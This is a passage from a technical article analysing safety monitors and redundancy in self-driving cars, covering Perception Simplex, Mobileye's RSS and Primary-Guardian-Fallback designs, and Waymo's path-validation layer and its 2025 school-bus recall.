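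In the 2026 tests, Perception Simplex interfered with normal driving much more. The undetected obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. TransFuser++ alone passed it in all ten runs, taking about 10.5 seconds. With Perception Simplex, the car completed the route in only one of ten runs, in 15.3 seconds, and braked to a halt in the others. The safety layer had no information about lanes, so it treated the obstacle as if it were in the car's path.

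The new design, Synergistic Simplex, gives the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther away. The car completed seven of the ten runs and still avoided every collision with an obstacle in its own lane.

This departs from a basic principle of Simplex, because the safety layer now depends on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the borrowed information and the obstacle detection don't depend on each other. The safety layer may not use anything that the main obstacle detector also relies on, because one fault could then mislead both.

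The analysis also gives the risk of a dangerous failure when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone causes a dangerous failure, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The table gives the total probability, with an invented example where f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

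| Design | Probability of a dangerous failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | about 50% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. But the increase is small only if f₃ is small or the two faults seldom occur together. In their test, both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end network. Neither output feeds into the other, but a fault in a shared part of the network could corrupt both at once (a common-cause failure).

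The safety layer can also send the obstacle's position to the planner, which may be able to steer around the obstacle if it gets the position early enough. TransFuser++ can't accept such input, so the researchers tried this in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane.

### What falls outside the guarantee

The guarantee excludes anything lower than the chosen minimum height. At long range, only one beam may hit a plank or a person lying on the road. The algorithm also treats any surface that rises at less than 10 degrees as road.

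Moving obstacles are a more serious gap. The proof covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, since moving away only gives the car more room to stop. It doesn't cover someone walking into the car's lane. The safety layer may still brake for that person, but it isn't guaranteed to stop the car in time. The same applies to a child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, because no detector can detect the child before then. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the guarantee fits motorways best, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. But motorway speeds are well above the 64 km/h that their simulated lidar allowed.

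By the rule of thumb in *Perception Simplex*, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 100 metres becomes 10 metres in haze, which limits the car to about 33 km/h with half a second of delay. In dense fog the range is 1 metre. The simulated lidar's beams first reach the road 3.9 metres away, so the algorithm would have no road point to start from and the guarantee would no longer hold. The car must also measure visibility correctly to calculate its maximum safe speed, a problem *Perception Simplex* leaves to other work.

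The researchers assume that the lidar works. If it fails and returns no points, the safety layer's list of obstacles is empty, just as it is on a clear road, so the layer never brakes. A separate test has to detect the failure, for instance by checking that the lidar still returns the usual points from the road surface. If the learned detector relies on the same lidar, it may fail at the same time.

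Finally, the safety layer acts only when the mission layer fails to detect an object. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car and the mission layer misses it, so the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. They defend this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the safety layer can't judge which is better. But the safety layer also won't brake when the mission layer detects a person and predicts that person's path wrongly, as in Tempe. Catching that error requires a check on the car's planned path, such as Waymo's.

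### Why the checker stays simple

A more capable checker could handle moving people, recognise harmless objects and cause fewer needless stops. But it would probably need a neural network, and then its designers could no longer prove what it detects. Proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. Researchers have verified some networks, but only small ones or for small sets of inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still recommends Simplex-style protection for this reason.

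An engineer can trace each Depth Clustering result to a few angles and distances. The engineer can also easily describe its failures in advance, such as missing objects under half a metre at 75 metres. A learned detector may miss a large, plainly visible object for reasons nobody can state. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, an unusual background or misleading sticker that makes the network miss an object is unlikely to make Depth Clustering miss it too.

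A simple program also runs at a more predictable speed. Depth Clustering processes nearly 170,000 lidar points in about 40 milliseconds on a single processor core of a small computer. Nesti and colleagues note that neural networks usually run on large software libraries and graphics processors designed for good average speed, so some results arrive late. In their design, the monitor and safe controller run in a separate, protected part of the same chip, and the monitor can switch to the safe controller when a result is late.

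### What the safety standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out how carmakers should deal with such risks. The April 2026 risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues uses all three: ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, including software errors. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. These ratings determine a level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements for design and testing. Developers can divide a strict requirement between two components if they are sufficiently independent. This makes a Simplex design attractive, because a small checker can meet most of a requirement that a neural network could hardly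 meet.

The standard doesn't mention deep neural networks, but Bansal and colleagues interpret it as barring a safety layer from using unverified output from a learned component. They therefore needed a proof before they let their safety layer use the detected lanes.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in an unfamiliar setting because the design isn't good enough for that situation, even though the sensors and computer work as designed. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can improve the system or restrict its use, such as by limiting speed in haze.

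ISO/PAS 8800 applies to machine learning in cars and gives the most detailed guidance of the three. It addresses weaknesses such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and its recommendations include redundancy, tests with disturbed inputs and more varied training data. A second obstacle detector is one form of redundancy, but none of the three documents prescribes a particular kind of monitor.

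Pavlitska and colleagues rated five weaknesses of camera-based detectors using the ISO 26262 method and a similar one for deliberate attacks. They rated the safety impact of implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, as relatively low. They considered the hazard of a false obstacle causing a wrong manoeuvre, and judged that a driver might regain control. For attacks, they rated the risk as medium because a monitor could detect an implausible object. They still made plausibility checks on perception outputs a safety goal.

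They considered failures in unfamiliar conditions more dangerous, since an undetected object can lead to a fatal collision that the driver has no time to prevent. Perception Simplex addresses this kind of failure.

The ratings are the researchers' judgment and aren't based on accident data. The lower rating for implausible outputs also assumes a driver who can take over. A robotaxi has no such driver, so a false obstacle that makes it brake hard or swerve would deserve a higher rating.

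## Mobileye: fixed abstractions and a guardian for each decision

Perception Simplex adds one check, for solid obstacles, to existing driving software. Mobileye, a Jerusalem company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds checks into the design from the start. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argue that an end-to-end system learns rare situations too slowly. They divide the driving task into parts with fixed outputs, write some rules of safe driving as formulas, and use a second system to accept or reject the first system's output. How much the second system helps depends on how often both systems fail at the same time, which is very hard to measure.

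### Bias, variance and the sensing state

*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) divides a learned system's error into bias and variance. Bias comes from a design too limited to represent reality fully, and more data doesn't remove it. Variance comes from fitting the training examples too closely and then doing badly on new ones. Restricting the design usually lowers variance but raises bias.

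Mobileye restricts its planner to working from a "sensing state", a description of the road users, lanes and obstacles around the car, instead of the images. Anything the description leaves out, such as a driver waving a pedestrian across, can't affect the plan, so the sensing state adds bias. An end-to-end network can avoid this bias, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that it needs exponentially more data.

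They also concede that an end-to-end network has some bias too, because it has to fit on the car's computer, and that it needs less data if it has a second output that lists objects. They add that a modular system can include a part that skips the sensing state. Mobileye's has an extra output that produces control commands directly, as a less reliable backup.

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) explains why such a list helps. If a tractor is parked beside the road, the human driver doesn't react to it, so a network that learns only from the driver's steering and braking learns almost nothing from the scene. A network trained to find every vehicle does learn from it, and is then better prepared for a tractor in its own lane.

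The same idea makes testing quicker. Suppose a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one moment out of 1,000, and the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000. If vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, the detector misses a vehicle in a dangerous position in at most one moment in 10 million. Engineers can establish this by measuring the miss rate on all vehicles, without waiting for dangerous moments.

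The assumption is reasonable for ordinary cars, which are easier to detect when they are close. It is doubtful when a vehicle is dangerous because of something unusual, as when a lorry is lying on its side across the lane. In tests, Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors miss far more objects in unfamiliar settings.

### Common mistakes and rare events

An end-to-end network that imitates people learns which path a human driver would probably take. In the slides for their 2024 lecture *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object that this favours "common & incorrect" behaviour over "rare & correct" behaviour. Their main example is the stop sign, where most drivers slow down without stopping completely. If 80% of the drivers in the training data do this, a network that picks the most probable path will never stop fully, even if it is trained on more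 data of the same kind.

Developers can remove the rolling stops from the data, as Elon Musk says Tesla did. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply that this only moves the hand-written rules into the preparation of the data, where bugs may be harder to find. Developers can also train the network further with rewards for correct behaviour, which the slides mention as the solution for language models. The objection therefore applies to systems trained by imitation alone, not to every end-to-end system.

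Rare situations are a separate problem. Mobileye's target in its work with carmakers is one failure in 10 million hours of driving. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a system that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 different situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. Developers would have to fix 900 of them to reach the target. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would run into about one failure a day, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that fixing the 900 would take around three years.

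Their estimate is too low even on their own assumptions, because failures become rarer as developers fix them. With that correction, the expected time is about 1,000 × ln 10, or 2,300 days, more than six years. A larger fleet would need less time. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many such situations exist or how common each one is.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, add that common situations can drown out rare ones during training. They analyse a small network in which 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and the label shows one of them at random. Each rare situation has a single correct answer and appears with probability p. Over T training steps, its examples push the relevant weights in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT. The common examples push the same weights back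 and forth at random, by a total proportional to √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is

p√(Td)

so the network needs at least about 1/(dp²) steps. A situation that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as many.

The size of the problem depends on d. If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, the formula gives a billion examples, about 1,000 of which show the rare situation. If d is a million, it gives a million examples, and a single example of the rare situation may be enough. The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, and the claim that deeper networks do worse is a conjecture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that their result doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

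### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye sets safe distances by formula rather than leaving them to learning. In 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced the company's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model (RSS), which turns five rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way by force. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

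For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- vᵣ and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b: the least it must then brake
- B: the most the front car is assumed to brake

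The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers up to 10.25 metres while it responds and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car needs 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving.

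If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b after the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again. The paper proves that the rear car will never hit the front car if it does this, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. RSS doesn't have to predict what the front car will do, because the formula covers everything within those limits.

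Setting the limits means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the paper proposes that regulators do this. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the gap in the example shrinks to 22 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, the gap grows to 65 metres, which would make normal motorway traffic impossible.

RSS also contains assumptions about pedestrians. A car may drive as if no one hidden behind a parked vehicle will suddenly run into its path, because otherwise it would have to drive very slowly on every residential street. If a child does run out, the car may hit the child even though it followed RSS perfectly.

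According to *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, RSS is widely adopted and its distances are intentionally conservative. *The Safety Shell* (2023) shows a drawback of that caution in simulations with deliberately introduced faults. RSS failed to keep the car moving in both tests where an object stayed ahead of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². The paper compared RSS with its own design, which needed such hard braking in only one of the tests, at higher speeds.

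### RSS needs correct perception

The 2017 paper first develops its driving policy for a "utopic sensing state", a perfect description of the surroundings. If the front car in the example above is travelling at 15 m/s but the perception system reports 20, RSS treats a 40-metre gap as safe when the safe gap is about 51 metres. If the perception system misses the front car altogether, RSS has no speed or distance to put into the formula.

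RSS would not have needed Uber's assumptions about where Elaine Herzberg was heading, but it would still have needed her sideways speed, which Uber's software lost track of whenever it changed her label.

This dependence is easy to overlook. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of safety guarantees for computer-controlled machines, found that the guarantees seldom specify their assumptions about perception, which makes them brittle when conditions change. Researchers have tried to extend RSS to uncertain perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version that compares the actions RSS would allow in the reported scene with those it would allow in a trusted reference. If an action is allowed only in the reported scene, the perception error is dangerous. This comparison is useful in testing, where a reference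 exists. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, mentions neural networks' confidence scores and inconsistencies between sensors as other aids.

Mobileye's safety methodology aims for zero accidents caused by driving decisions, which RSS is supposed to ensure. For perception, it aims only to make dangerous errors very rare, and it relies on combining several sensors to do so.

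### Three sensors, trained together or separately

The 2024 slides use an artificial example to argue that feeding camera, radar and lidar data into one network can waste the most complicated sensor. Let the correct answer y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, such as "brake" or "don't brake". The radar and lidar readings, x₁ and x₂, each equal y except in a share ε of cases. The camera provides three numbers, x₃, x₄ and x₅. None of them alone helps predict y, but their product equals y, again with an error rate of ε. The product stands for the complicated patterns a network has to learn from images. The three sensors' errors are independent.

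Suppose a network has learned to use only the radar and lidar. When they disagree, it can only guess.

| Radar and lidar | Probability | Chance of a wrong answer | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − ε)² | 0 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 2ε(1 − ε) | ½ | ε − ε² |
| Both wrong | ε² | 1 | ε² |

The total is exactly ε, so two sensors do no better than one. The camera could settle the disagreements, but with ε = 0.001 they occur in only one example in 500. In the rest, the network gets little benefit from learning the difficult product.

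According to the theorem in the slides, joint training stays at an error of ε for about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera's pattern alone. With ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 times as long. If developers instead train one network per sensor and take a majority vote, the result is wrong only when at least two networks are wrong, which has a probability of 3ε² − 2ε³, or about three in a million.

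The theorem describes a delay, not a permanent failure. It also assumes ordinary training from scratch. Developers could avoid the problem by training the camera part first, or by randomly withholding the radar and lidar data during training, as HDNET did with the map. The network would then have to learn from the camera.

Outside tests support parts of the argument. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) found that training several modules jointly can fail completely, even when each module can learn once the others are trained and fixed. The paper calls its examples "somewhat contrived" and leaves open whether real tasks have the same problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that the usual training method favours a shortcut in a related artificial problem.

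*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), which Shalev-Shwartz co-wrote, used images that each had a hidden label of +1 or −1. The task was to output the product of the labels of k images. Networks trained only on the product succeeded with one or two images but failed with three or more, even after 20,000 training steps. Networks that also learned from the individual labels did much better after only 2,500 steps.

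But *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) trained small networks to find a product of three inputs among 50, and the networks succeeded even when 49% of the training labels were flipped at random. It also gives cases where end-to-end training works but training one layer at a time can't, a counterexample to a principle that Shalev-Shwartz and a colleague had proposed. The result doesn't refute the theorem, because these networks had no easy sensor to rely on, but it does show that joint training can sometimes learn products of this kind. All of these problems are artificial, so they can't show how large the effect is with real cameras, radars and lidars.

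### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote among three sensors reduces both misses and false alarms. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects a danger, it almost never misses one, but it has about three times as many false alarms as with one sensor. If it brakes only when all three agree, it misses about three times as many dangers. If it brakes when at least two agree, both error rates fall to about 3ε², where ε is the error rate of a single sensor.

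Majority voting works only if systems can give the same answer. Three systems that each draw the lane ahead will produce three slightly different curves, so none has a majority. Averaging paths can be dangerous, because if one passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average may run straight into it.

For such cases, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz propose an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary and fallback systems each predict where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise.

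Suppose each of the three fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The guardian fails if it accepts a wrong prediction or rejects a right one. The final result can be wrong in three ways:

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | Right or wrong | ε² |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |
| Right | Rejects it | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |

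The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote. With ε = 0.001, about three results in a million are wrong, compared with 1,000 in a million for the primary alone.

This works only if the guardian is as reliable as the other two. If it misses 10% of the primary's errors, at least 100 results in a million are wrong. A guardian that is too strict also adds errors, because nothing checks the fallback. Rejecting 5% of correct predictions adds about 50 errors in a million.

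The arrangement resembles Simplex, but the fallback doesn't have to be simple enough to verify. The theorem requires only that each part fail rarely and independently of the others, so all three could be neural networks.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a similar design, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). It calculates safety limits separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. According to the paper, ISO 26262 requires each channel to meet the original safety requirement by itself, even when the channels are redundant.

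### When failures share a cause

The figure of three in a million holds only if the three systems fail independently. Suppose 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, such as a wrong clock signal. With ε = 0.001, the probability of a shared failure is 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The other 99% of failures are independent and add 3 × 0.00099², or about 2.9 in a million. The total is about 12.9 in a million, more than four times the original figure, and over three quarters of it comes from the shared cause.

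Improving the individual systems makes the shared cause even more dominant:

| Failure rate of each system | Errors per million from independent failures | Errors per million from the shared cause | Part due to the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 | 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.029 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 99.7% |

If every system fails one-tenth as often, coinciding independent errors fall by a factor of 100, but shared errors fall only by a factor of ten. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the shared cause dominates once it accounts for more than about 0.3% of each system's failures.

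Mobileye's 2017 paper allows for some dependence between systems by assuming that two systems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. This gives a bound of 3cp² for missed dangers, where p is each system's failure rate. Including false alarms doubles the bound to 6cp². If c is 1, each system can fail about once in 77,000 hours and still meet the paper's target of one dangerous error in a billion hours, so engineers can test each system separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

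But such a test can't establish that c is small. If c were 1,000, the combined system could make a dangerous error once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate. A test of 100,000 hours would still have about a 90% chance of recording no such errors. The claim of near-independence must therefore rest mainly on engineering arguments.

The paper argues that the sensors work on different physical principles. Radar works well in bad weather, but metal objects can cause it to make errors that a camera wouldn't. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report reflections from droplets as objects. The bound counts these opposite errors separately.

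Other researchers are less confident. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of simple networks were correlated when they processed data from the same sensor. It didn't test different kinds of sensor, but it warns against assuming that errors are independent across them either. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists two common causes that can defeat a monitor: a shared service such as GPS, and situations that are difficult for several sensors.

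*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults unrelated to the weather. A software error can freeze or delay the sensor data before the system combines it. If the calibration of the sensors' relative positions is wrong, objects appear in the wrong place even though every sensor seems to be working. Using different kinds of sensor doesn't prevent either fault.

### Failures that repeat

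Redundancy also works poorly against errors that recur whenever a certain situation arises. In a 2025 talk, Shashua distinguished these reproducible errors from "black swans", isolated failures that are hard to predict or repeat. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Mobileye uses Primary-Guardian-Fallback against black swans and tries to eliminate reproducible errors that pose an unreasonable risk. Hitting a baby lying on the road is one such error, whereas two flat tyres at once count as a reasonable risk.

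*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements. The car must fail no more often than human drivers do, and the company must eliminate unreasonable risks and disclose which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement isn't enough on its own, because a car could have a low average failure rate and still hit every person who lies in the road.

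Mobileye built an AI agent called Meteor to find reproducible errors. In an example from *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), Meteor examines a detector's mistakes and suggests that the detector depended on seeing a person's head, torso and legs in the usual arrangement. Meteor then searches the company's recordings for similar cases, such as people in draped clothing or with their feet hidden by a car bonnet. If the detector does clearly worse on these cases than on average, they become extra training data. If there are too few recordings, a generative model produces more.

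Meteor addresses the same weakness as Schwalbe and colleagues' limb rule, but it corrects the detector with extra training data instead of adding a check. Mobileye thus combines fixed abstractions with a great deal of learning. The post explains the method but doesn't report miss rates before and after the extra training.

### What Mobileye had deployed or certified by 2026

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) announced two completely separate self-driving systems that the company intended to combine in one car. One uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar. Mobileye states that the probability that both miss an object is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it, which is true only if they fail independently.

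Mobileye has tested this design on public roads. It received approval through TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, to drive cars with its Mobileye Drive system on all German roads with a safety driver on board, according to IoT World Today's *Mobileye Steps up Self-Driving Operations in Germany*. Each system has 13 cameras, six radars and nine lidars. In *Compound AI* (2025), Mobileye says that its combination of separate modules, redundant sensors and RSS underlies both its driver-assistance products and its self-driving systems.

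Mobileye is also adding more learned components. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports Shashua's account of a system that learns in simulation how road users react to one another. A fast layer handles steering and braking. A slower one interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic, and can make the car drive more cautiously but doesn't control it directly. Shashua said the company could simulate a billion hours of training overnight.

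The main outside assessment came in March 2026, when TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision under defined conditions. According to Mobileye (2026), auditors spent a year reviewing its processes, policies and safety responsibilities, and found that they met Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* also reported the decision.

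The audit covered how Mobileye manages safety. It didn't approve a vehicle for sale, and Mobileye describes regulatory approval as a later step. The announcement doesn't include a measured failure rate for the perception system or an estimate of how often the camera and radar-lidar subsystems fail together.

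## Waymo: a check on the planned path, and the dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also has one system check another, but it checks the planned path. A large learned model proposes a path, and a separate onboard layer tests it against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo presents this layer as a reason to trust its design over end-to-end networks that lack one. Yet between September 2025 and November 2026, its cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes. In some of these cases, the car had detected the hazard correctly but still planned a bad path, which is the kind of error a path check should catch.

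### How the model proposes a path

In its December 2025 post, Waymo describes one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, a sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, which hold much more detail but in a form that only other networks can use.

The slow part is a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's Gemini and then tuned it on driving data to recognise rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lanes beside the fire are physically clear.

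A world decoder then uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do, draw a map of the road and generate paths for the car. It also produces signals for checking those paths.

Training can adjust Waymo's whole model to reduce errors in the final path, as in an end-to-end system. Waymo still keeps an explicit list of objects because it makes checking paths and simulating situations easier. A program can measure the distance between a path and a pedestrian on the list, and a simulator can move that pedestrian to test a different situation. Both are difficult when the model represents the pedestrian only as a pattern in thousands of numbers.

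The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" models and uses their outputs to train smaller "student" models, which drive the cars. According to Waymo, the students keep their teachers' superior performance, but the post gives no figures for rare objects, where a smaller network's performance might drop the most.

### Maps, and the "brittle human priors"

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, explains why the company moved to a few large models. Developers used to build separate networks for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and the collection became impossible to maintain. Thirumalai writes that larger models learn what is relevant from the data "rather than brittle human priors".

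The same post calls detailed maps a powerful prior. The car treats its map as one more input alongside the sensors. The map helps when visibility is poor, and it lets the computer focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo therefore still uses human knowledge but keeps much of it outside the networks, in the map they take as input and the rules that check the path they produce.

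A map prior can mislead the car when the road has changed. In an invented example, the odds that a given freeway lane is closed are 1 to 10,000, and the cones in the camera image are 1,000 times more likely if the lane is closed than if it is open. Seeing the cones raises the odds of a closure to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%, which is still enough for a cautious planner to slow the car. If the car also receives a list of planned roadworks that raises the prior odds to 1 to 10, the same cones make a closure 99% probable.

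### What a path check can calculate

Waymo describes the validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that monitors every path the main model proposes. The layer tests each path against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer intervenes.

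Waymo doesn't list the limits, but some physical ones are easy to work out. A car at speed v on a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 20 m/s on a curve with a 50-metre radius, that is 8 m/s². Tyres on a wet road may provide only about 5 m/s², so the check should reject the path. The check needs only the path and an estimate of grip for this, not the object list.

A collision test also needs a prediction of where other road users will be. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. She will reach the path in two seconds, and a car travelling at 15 m/s will reach the same point at the same time. The check rejects the path because the two predicted positions coincide. Like any trajectory check, it can't do this for a pedestrian who isn't on the list of detected objects.

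Checking compliance with traffic law depends even more on perception. To determine whether the car must stop for a school bus, the check needs information on whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its red lights are flashing and, in many US states, whether a median divides the road. Learned networks supply most of this information, so even if the rule is a hard constraint, the car will follow it only as reliably as the networks recognise the situation.

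An AI-based layer can judge far more situations, such as a reckless merge, than the simple checker in Perception Simplex can. But the AI layer's designers can't offer the same kind of proof that it will catch a given error.

### A pedestrian missing from both

In the August post, Waymo calls the validation layer independent. In the December post, Waymo lists on-road safety validation among the uses of the main model's objects, and the model also generates validation signals. The two descriptions are compatible if the layer judges the path separately but gets at least some of its information about the road from the model it is checking. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the layer also searches the raw sensor data for obstacles.

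The answer matters most for missed detections. Let m be the number of dangerous paths per million miles that the model proposes because it has missed an object, and b the number it proposes although it has detected everything. The check catches a share c of the errors in b. If it has sensing of its own, it also catches a share s of those in m. The number of dangerous paths that get through is

m(1 − s) + b(1 − c)

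The table uses invented values of m = 1 and b = 9.

| Check | c | s | Dangerous paths per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Uses the model's object list | 99% | 0 | 1.09 |
| The same, with better rules | 99.9% | 0 | 1.01 |
| Also finds half of the missed objects | 99% | 50% | 0.59 |

With these values, a check without its own sensing removes almost 90% of the danger, because most of it comes from bad planning. After that, better rules hardly help, since missed objects cause nearly all the remaining danger. A check that can find half of the missed objects nearly halves the remaining danger.

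Separate sensing would not make the two systems fully independent either. If Waymo trained both on the same recordings, both might miss a person in an unfamiliar setting, which would be a common-cause failure.

Waymo's method of finding mistakes after a drive has a similar weakness. An AI system called the Critic reviews millions of road miles a week, along with simulated ones, and flags bad driving. Without a good critic, Thirumalai writes, the driving system would be "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the driving system all derive from the same foundation model. The Critic has more time than the car and can use the recording to check what happened next, so it should catch some of what the car misses. But the car and the Critic could both miss a kind of pedestrian that the shared model has never learned to recognise.

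Waymo also gives no figures in either post for how often the layer rejects a path, how many rejections are unnecessary, or how many dangerous paths it lets through. It doesn't explain what the car does after a rejection either. If the car brakes hard each time, false alarms would cause the same trouble as they do with the other checks.

### The school-bus recall

Recalls provide the best outside evidence about Waymo's mistakes. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe it in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, the recall usually means a software update.

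Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay there until the lights go off. In late 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle and then move it out of the way.

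This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new version reached most cars in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software treated a car as being in the way of a priority vehicle when the car should have stayed where it was. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it.

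Two sensible rules conflicted here. Staying stopped for the bus is a legal duty, while keeping out of the way of priority vehicles is a soft constraint with obvious exceptions, yet the software let the soft constraint override the legal duty. This mistake differs from Uber's in Tempe, where the software misidentified the object, but in both cases a stated assumption did harm because of a prediction from another part of the software.

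Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo sent all 3,067 affected vehicles a correction that gave priority to staying stopped. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

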